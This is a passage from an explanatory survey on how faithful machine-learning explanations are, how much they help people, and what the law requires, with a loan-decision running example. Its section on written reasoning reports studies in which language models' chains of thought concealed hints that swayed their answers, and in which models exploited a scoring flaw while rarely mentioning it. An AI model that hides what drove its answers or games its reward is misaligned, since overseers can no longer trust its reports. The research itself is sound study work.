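*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the test images. If a photograph contains only one object, maps from trained and random networks may both highlight it. The study put two objects in each picture and trained networks to label one or the other. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. So a method that fails the original test may still suit some uses. Passing is also weak evidence, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still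 be wrong.

### Deleting features and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the features that supposedly mattered and run the model again. If debt was decisive, replacing it with the average should change the score. For images, researchers blank out the pixels ranked most important and measure how fast accuracy falls.

Testing an explanation by deleting features can go wrong when either of two features is enough to produce the same output. Suppose a network refuses anyone with either missed payments or high debt, and an applicant has both. Deleting either one leaves the refusal in place, so whichever feature is deleted first appears useless. Zhou, Booth and colleagues raise this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021).

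Blanked-out images are also unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker and colleagues found that a standard network was right on 76.7% of ordinary test images, but on only 0.5% after they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels. When they trained a new network on images with 90% of the pixels blanked out, it was right on 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from the lost information.

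Their own test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), builds retraining in:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by the importance that the method gives them.
2. Replace the top share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare the drop in accuracy with the drop after deleting pixels at random.

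On three image datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation never did better than random deletion and usually did worse. Averaging a method's maps over noisy copies of the image didn't help, but squaring the values before averaging helped a great deal. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for future work.

ROAR's weakness is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one that needed explaining. If the lender's model used income, but a model retrained without income does equally well using postcode, accuracy doesn't fall and ROAR penalises a correct explanation. Hooker and colleagues reply that they delete features in stages, so accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature has gone. That would reveal the redundancy, but not which of the features the original model used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that scores partly reflect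 the structure of the data, whatever the model or method, and advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone. ROAR seems better at showing which features in a dataset are informative than which ones a particular network used. That may be why plain gradients can pass the randomisation test and fail ROAR.

### Planting a known rule

Researchers can come close to knowing the correct explanation if they decide in advance what the model will have to learn. Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled photographs of easily confused bird species, so nothing about the birds could predict the labels. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that scores well on new images must be using the alteration, so a map that faithfully explains its predictions should put nearly all its weight there.

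They trained 100 networks, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five saliency methods they tried on these networks consistently put nearly all the weight on the altered region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the weight there when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would put 40% there. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark than at showing that a network had relied on its absence, which would mislead anyone studying a negative prediction.

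The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues changed every article in positive beer reviews to "the" and every article in negative ones to "a", again with random labels. Some people read a network's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, as a measure of each word's importance. The network was right more than 97% of the time, so it had to be using the articles. Yet the articles made up 7.9% of the words and got only 8.6% of the attention. Models that first select a few words and then classify from those alone did much better. They still sometimes selected articles that Zhou and colleagues had made irrelevant, which would suggest that those words mattered too.

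This test needs careful design, because a network may not learn everything the researcher plants. In *AttributionLab* (2023), a network reached 100% accuracy by using planted objects at the edge of the image and ignoring equally informative ones in the centre. An explanation that gave the centre no weight would have been right. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of the rule by adding a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images. As networks rely more on the block, a good method should give less weight to the real content.

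Watermarks are a relevant test because finding such artefacts is one of the main reasons for using these methods. Defenders can fairly say that a watermark is a crude stand-in for the patterns that matter in a medical scan, and Zhou and colleagues would also like more realistic alterations. They advise doing a dry run first, by training a model that must rely on a known feature and checking that the chosen method finds it.

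### When explanations disagree

Few users make such a dry run, and many simply compare several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. They looked mainly at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures, such as

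feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

They compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. On the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across regions, while integrated gradients and an averaged form of the gradient had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

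In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%) and that one explanation better matched their intuition (32%). They chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements. The widely quoted figure of 86% comes from only 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work, 12 of whom either followed a personal rule of thumb or had no way to settle it.

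Two explanations can disagree without either being false. For the lender's applicant, income had a gradient of 0 and a Shapley value of +5, and both were correct because they measure different things. Nearly all the data scientists accepted that the raw numbers weren't comparable, but they still expected the same features to rank highest, which the definitions don't guarantee.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be all of faithful, stable and complete. Equally good models can rely on different variables, as they did on the FICO loan data. If one training run produces a model that uses income and the next produces one that uses postcode, a faithful ranking must change between them, so it isn't stable. The lender can avoid this by declaring the two features tied, but then the ranking is incomplete.

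Deliberate deception is a further risk, since people can make attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

### What the impossibility theorem says

SHAP's popularity owes much to the conditions it satisfies. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two such conditions prevent it from reliably answering some of the questions people bring to it. The first is the adding-up rule, which they call completeness. With φ for the attributions and E[f(X)] for the average output over the baseline, it reads:

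φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The other is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. For such a model, the two conditions together leave only one possible answer:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

This formula compares the function's value at the applicant's figure with its average value elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether the function rises or falls at her figure. Suppose two lenders use models based only on debt. Both give her a score of 40 and the average applicant 50, so debt gets −10 from both. Slightly less debt would raise her score at one lender but lower it at the other, whose curve has a kink. She can't tell from the −10 whether slightly less debt would help her.

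The theorem makes this general. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ, for instance that it rises or that it falls. The user may apply any decision rule at all to the attributions. Let specificity be the rule's guaranteed chance of being right when the first hypothesis holds, and sensitivity the same for the second. For any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients,

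specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1. The theorem assumes that the class of models includes functions with a few such kinks, as neural networks do. It also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about.

Without further knowledge of the model, a positive attribution doesn't show that raising a feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. People still draw these conclusions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome.

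Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on trained networks, which may be easier to explain than the worst possible model covered by the guarantee. They used five tables of data, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images. For each feature, they used the explanations to judge whether increasing or decreasing it would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images.

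A stronger defence is that SHAP was designed to divide up a difference from the average, and the theorem doesn't show that it does this badly. The theorem also leaves several ways of answering the user's question. Most attribution methods work on linear models. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, the user can simply run the model with different inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, then n random trials detect an effect of size ε within the range δ with probability

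1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to a group of ten pixels. Checking one particular change still takes only one run.

### Written reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning appears to explain the answer. If the lender's model writes a page of reasoning and then drafts a refusal letter, the compliance officer might take that page as the explanation. Researchers test whether such reasoning is true to the model by planting a hint in the prompt, seeing whether the answer follows it, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

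In one test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct option was always "(A)". The models were then more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for the wrong answer. Across all the biases tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

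Later models were trained to reason at length, which might have made their written reasoning a more accurate account of how they reached their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by asking each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

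The usual reply is that such hints are too easy. A model can follow "the professor thinks it's C" without working anything out, so it has no need to mention the hint in its reasoning. The evaluation organisation METR tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models could use a hint only by working through it in writing, their chains of thought almost always showed them using it. A chain of thought may therefore be good evidence about long calculations but poor evidence about simple influences. The influences that concern the compliance officer, such as an applicant's postcode or surname, would be simple ones.

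Some newer models do part of their reasoning in activations rather than words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites studies that found these intermediate steps often don't cause the answer.

### Tests against random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported brain activity that tracked the emotions in the photographs, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that explanations of networks' internals need controls against similar false findings. It cites work in which probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits all produced plausible results on networks with random weights.

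Its remedy extends the randomisation test into a proper statistical one. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test need not be expensive.

The study trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none could be statistically distinguished from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. This comparison shows what training added. The other layers may still contain the information, because the input words contain much of the answer and a probe can still recover it after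 random layers have mixed it up.

Choosing the comparison takes some thought. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, found that shuffling the data was useless as a control because every smooth pattern passed easily. It instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls.

Random copies don't help researchers choose between explanations that fit the real network equally well. Suppose two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who switches off everything except A finds that the network still works, and concludes that A is the circuit. Another researcher does the same with B and concludes that B is the circuit. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. Setting A and B separately to chosen values would show that both affect the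 output, but in a large network researchers don't know in advance which interventions they need.

Some researchers expect better methods to fix these failures without any general theory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical controls, though they aren't called that. It accepts that exploratory work, which only generates hypotheses, doesn't need these controls.

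### Benchmarks for internal explanations

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark to compare methods on the same models and tasks. One part concerns circuits. A method selects the connections that it considers important for a task, and the test patches all the others with activations from a different prompt. The score is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, C is the circuit, N the whole network and ∅ the network with every component replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the network's preference. Averaged over many circuit sizes, randomly chosen circuits missed this target by about 0.7. A method that estimates each connection's effect with integrated gradients missed it by less than 0.1 in most comparisons.

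A circuit can reproduce the behaviour without being the mechanism, as the example of A and B shows. Mueller and colleagues therefore included a small model trained to contain a known circuit, which let them measure the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The best method scored 0.81 and random ranking 0.44. Testing each connection by patching, which had given nearly perfect circuits for the same task in GPT-2, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given this slow method too few examples. Even so, a method that does well on a model whose circuit is unknown won't necessarily find the known circuit in another model.

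The other part of the benchmark tests whether a model represents a particular step. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If researchers have found where it stores the carry, replacing that value with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer, so either the method missed part of the carry or the model doesn't add in quite this way. Across the benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons at locating such steps.

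*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) has since reported substantial gains on this part of the benchmark from methods that use non-linear functions to locate a step. These gains are hard to interpret because a sufficiently flexible function can score well even if the network doesn't carry out the step, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns. Running the same method on a randomised network would help show how much of the score comes from the function itself.

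## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness to the model and still not help a loan officer do his job better. He might skip it, misread it, or take it as a reason to stop checking the model's output. Researchers can only find out whether an explanation helps by testing it on people.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* distinguishes three levels of evaluation. At the application-grounded level, experts do their real task or part of it. Loan officers might decide applications with and without explanations, while researchers measure the quality of the decisions. At the human-grounded level, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation or saying which input change would alter it. At the functionally-grounded level, researchers use no human participants and measure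 a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of rules in a list. According to the paper, this last level is most suitable once experiments with people have validated the type of model being evaluated.

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. Only 253 mentioned a test with people in the title or abstract, and 128 of those had run one, which is 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. An earlier review they cite, of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, found that one in five included an evaluation with users. Some of the 128 studies were very weak. They asked participants only whether a method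 seemed explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

For a yes-or-no decision, the loan officer's accuracy is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of cases in which the model is right, a is how often he accepts right advice, and r is how often he rejects wrong advice. Appropriate reliance means that a and r are both high. An explanation that simply makes the model more persuasive raises a and lowers r.

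Suppose, using invented figures, that the model is right in 840 of 1,000 cases. Without explanations, the officer accepts 95% of the right advice and rejects 50% of the wrong advice, so he gets 878 cases right. With explanations, he accepts 97% of the right advice and rejects 40% of the wrong advice, so he gets 879 right. Average accuracy can therefore stay about the same while the officer catches fewer of the model's errors, in this case 64 of 160 instead of 80.

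### Clear models and an odd apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used either two of these facts or all eight. Some people also saw its formula, while for others it was a black box. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

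The first of their four experiments had 1,250 participants. As expected, people who saw the two-fact formula best predicted the model's output. But they followed its prices no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it didn't account for the mismatch between the number of bathrooms and bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

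A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole country, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the error, unless they had seen the warning. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then failed to notice the odd layout.

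Unfaithful explanations can't account for this, because the formula was the model itself. However, the participants were lay people doing a short online task, and a professional valuer might have noticed the third bathroom without any warning. The readable formula also helped the researchers, who designed the odd apartment after seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms.

### Advice that persuades whether right or wrong

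Earlier experiments had seemed more encouraging, since people who received explained advice usually did better than people working alone. But in every study that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) list in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI would have done better still without the person. The table gives four examples, the last from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with explained advice |
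|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting someone's income bracket (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Pricing homes (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When the AI is much more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person trust it more tends to improve the result. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was usually words highlighted by LIME.

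On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement on any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, as explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, so they may have learned to rely on the AI less.

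Better explanations did not solve the problem. Highlights chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy over highlights from LIME. When the AI was unsure, Bansal and colleagues also showed people the case for the second most likely answer. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but were no more accurate overall.

Experts can be misled too. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from written case histories and chest X-rays. Without AI, their accuracy was 73%. A sound model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if the model also provided heat maps. A deliberately biased model, for instance one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With heat maps the drop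 was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant difference. The clinicians were diagnosing test cases rather than patients in their care, but the result casts serious doubt on the idea that doctors will catch a faulty model by looking at its explanations.

Explanations from language models have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

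People can only notice an inconsistency if they read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study in which participants often spent little time on the explanations.

### Data scientists and their tools

Developers have more training and more time, but they also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists study a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used either SHAP or the charts of an additive model. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average.

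In one case, the researchers changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38, and only four people questioned it. One of the others couldn't say why 38 mattered but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Only one person noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

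Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important features look most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Across the whole survey, only 18% rated its readiness low.

People also read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, and with less mental effort, which gives some support to models that are designed to be readable. Data scientists missed faults when they used these tools, but the two studies can't show whether they would have missed more without them, because every participant had one.

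### Results across many studies

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined results from 27 articles, three times as many as in a 2022 meta-analysis. In all of them, participants chose between fixed options. People given advice with explanations did better than people given no advice, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. They did only slightly better than people given advice without explanations, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or a set of similar cases) made no significant difference.

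A broader meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference.

Most of this evidence comes from people who used a model only briefly. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks spent 13 minutes on average. A loan officer might use the same model for years, see which borrowers default, and gradually learn which explanations tend to accompany bad advice. Researchers have done little to test this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task, and several of those involved no explanations.

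### When explanations do help

Some experiments have found clear benefits. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on detecting deceptive text and finds that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In the hotel review study listed by Bansal and colleagues, people did barely better than guessing at this task, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Explanations could therefore have helped by persuading people to follow the AI more often. That would improve decisions, but a firm could improve them more by letting the AI decide.

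Explanations can also help by making an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI highlighted its route, because they could see where the route went through a wall. In easy mazes, the highlighting added little because people could check the answer themselves. The explanation helped only when checking it took less effort than solving the maze.

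This would also explain why people in the language model experiment benefited from sources and inconsistencies, since both gave them something to check. A highlighted line in a bank statement is useful to the loan officer because he can see whether the payment was late. If SHAP shows that debt lowered the applicant's score by 15 points, he has no similar way to judge whether 15 is too many. Even the highlighted line only helps him check the facts behind the decision, not whether the applicant will repay, which nobody can verify when the decision is made.

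*Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests that people could gain much more from explanations than they do. It estimates how accurate people could be if explanations helped them make full use of the information in each case. The possible improvement over having only the AI's prediction is roughly 10% on one of the two tasks it reanalyses and 15% on the other.

### Support for making sense of a system

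The psychologist Robert Hoffman and collaborators argue that many explanations are too shallow for people to learn much from them. Research on teaching suggests that people understand a complex system by working out an explanation for themselves, with the help of comparisons and examples of failure. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) therefore ranks explanations by how well they support this process, which it calls sense-making:

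1. Features the AI looked at, such as a heat map or a list of factors.
2. Examples of cases it got right.
3. Examples of cases it got wrong.
4. The rules or reasoning behind its decisions.
5. The reasons for its failures.
6. Ways to explore how changes to a case would affect the output, including counterfactuals.
7. Two-way interaction, in which the user corrects the system and both improve.

The researchers scored 34 explanation systems by the highest level each one reached. Nine were at level 1. Fourteen reached level 6 or 7 according to their individual scores, although the number in the paper's conclusion is 11.

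The explanations tested by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and by Kaur and colleagues both scored 1, and the highlighted words in the review tasks presumably would too. A defender of explanations could reasonably say that the best-known negative results come from the shallowest kind. But the ranking is based on theories of learning, and the paper leaves open whether higher levels lead to better understanding. Haag's meta-analysis gives some reason to doubt that they do, because counterfactuals (level 6) did not significantly outperform feature attributions (level 1). The ranking grew out of the DARPA programme, which ran its own user studies.

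Not everyone wants a deeper explanation. For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails as much as how it works, and many needed access to an engineer or vendor they trusted. A loan officer might learn more from a list of the model's past mistakes, or a phone call to its developer, than from an explanation of every score.

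### Learning something new from a model

Scientists and other experts may want to learn from a model rather than decide whether to accept a particular output. It is easier to check whether explanations help with this, because the experts can apply what they learned to new cases.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned the game by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They treated each direction as a candidate concept, and kept only the concepts that another network could learn from example positions and that did not already appear in human play. Four top grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to further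 examples. All four did better on a new set of puzzles afterwards.

The new puzzles are a good test of whether the grandmasters had learned something they could apply. But the study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters also saw positions and moves rather than a description of each concept, so they may have learned something different from what the researchers found in the network.

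In January 2026, Goodfire and the company Prima Mente reported a possible new biomarker for Alzheimer's disease. They studied a model that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. To check this, they built a much simpler classifier based on fragment length and tested it on a separate group of patients, where it generalized better than classifiers based on earlier types of biomarker.

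This check is valid even if the account of the original model was unfaithful, because the simpler classifier has to work by itself. It shows that fragment length helps to predict the disease, but not why. The difference in fragment length could come from the disease itself, from something else more common in these patients, or from how laboratories handle blood samples. Tests on more groups of patients could help rule out the last two, but biologists would still need laboratory experiments to find the mechanism.

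## What does the law require to be explained?

The law may require the lender to give the refused applicant an explanation, whether or not it would help her. In the European Union, she can ask how an automated system reached its result. In the United States, the lender must give her the main reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision. Neither legal system requires lenders to use a particular method, such as SHAP, or readable models.

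### The dispute over a European right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Firms may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When firms rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

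Neither article mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71, in the preamble, does. It lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital does not create a right by itself.

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to explanation. Legislators had considered putting one in the binding text but left it in the preamble. Articles 13 and 14 also use the same words about "logic" for information that firms must give before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, the lender could tell the applicant only that it scores people on income and debt.

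Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, for instance to contest the decision. They also questioned the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because someone who knows how a fixed model works and what data went in can work out why it gave its output. A person could do this by hand for the four-parameter loan formula, but not for a large neural network.

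### What the 2025 judgment settled

The case that settled much of this dispute began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract for €10 a month. It did so because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. The score Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had classed her as not creditworthy.

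One Austrian court found that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h). A second court, which had to enforce that decision, appointed an expert to say what CK should receive. The items included her data, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also added a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

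The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of a system does not excuse the firm from explaining it.

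The Court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had recommended.

The judgment leaves national courts to decide how much detail is enough, and it does not give CK an automatic right to everything on the expert's list. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Court ruled out Austria's approach of generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

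An earlier judgment, on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, widened the range of decisions that count as automated. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau can therefore owe an explanation even though the lender makes the final decision.

### The AI Act and its new dates

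The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties to explain. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions describing their capabilities and limits. These requirements help the loan officer and his employer but don't directly help the applicant.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring systems. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

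*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, explains why the AI Act's drafters went beyond the GDPR. Many lawyers believed that Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applied once a person reviewed each case, even if that person tended to defer to the machine. Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when the decision is not fully automated. Wendehorst and Dorffner think it covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome, although they accept that the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for it.

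Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For many loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 now does. It lets borrowers request a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026.

Articles 13 and 86 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A month earlier, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed Article 13 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published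 only one of the standards, on quality management.

The omnibus did not postpone Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that provisions the omnibus did not move keep their original dates, so Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. It may have little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

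The amended Act also exempts the operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in use by then, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exemption would let a private bank keep its current scoring model for years without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. An applicant refused in December 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR or the consumer credit rules.

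### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender cannot say only that she did not meet the required score or its internal standards.

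The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the time was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

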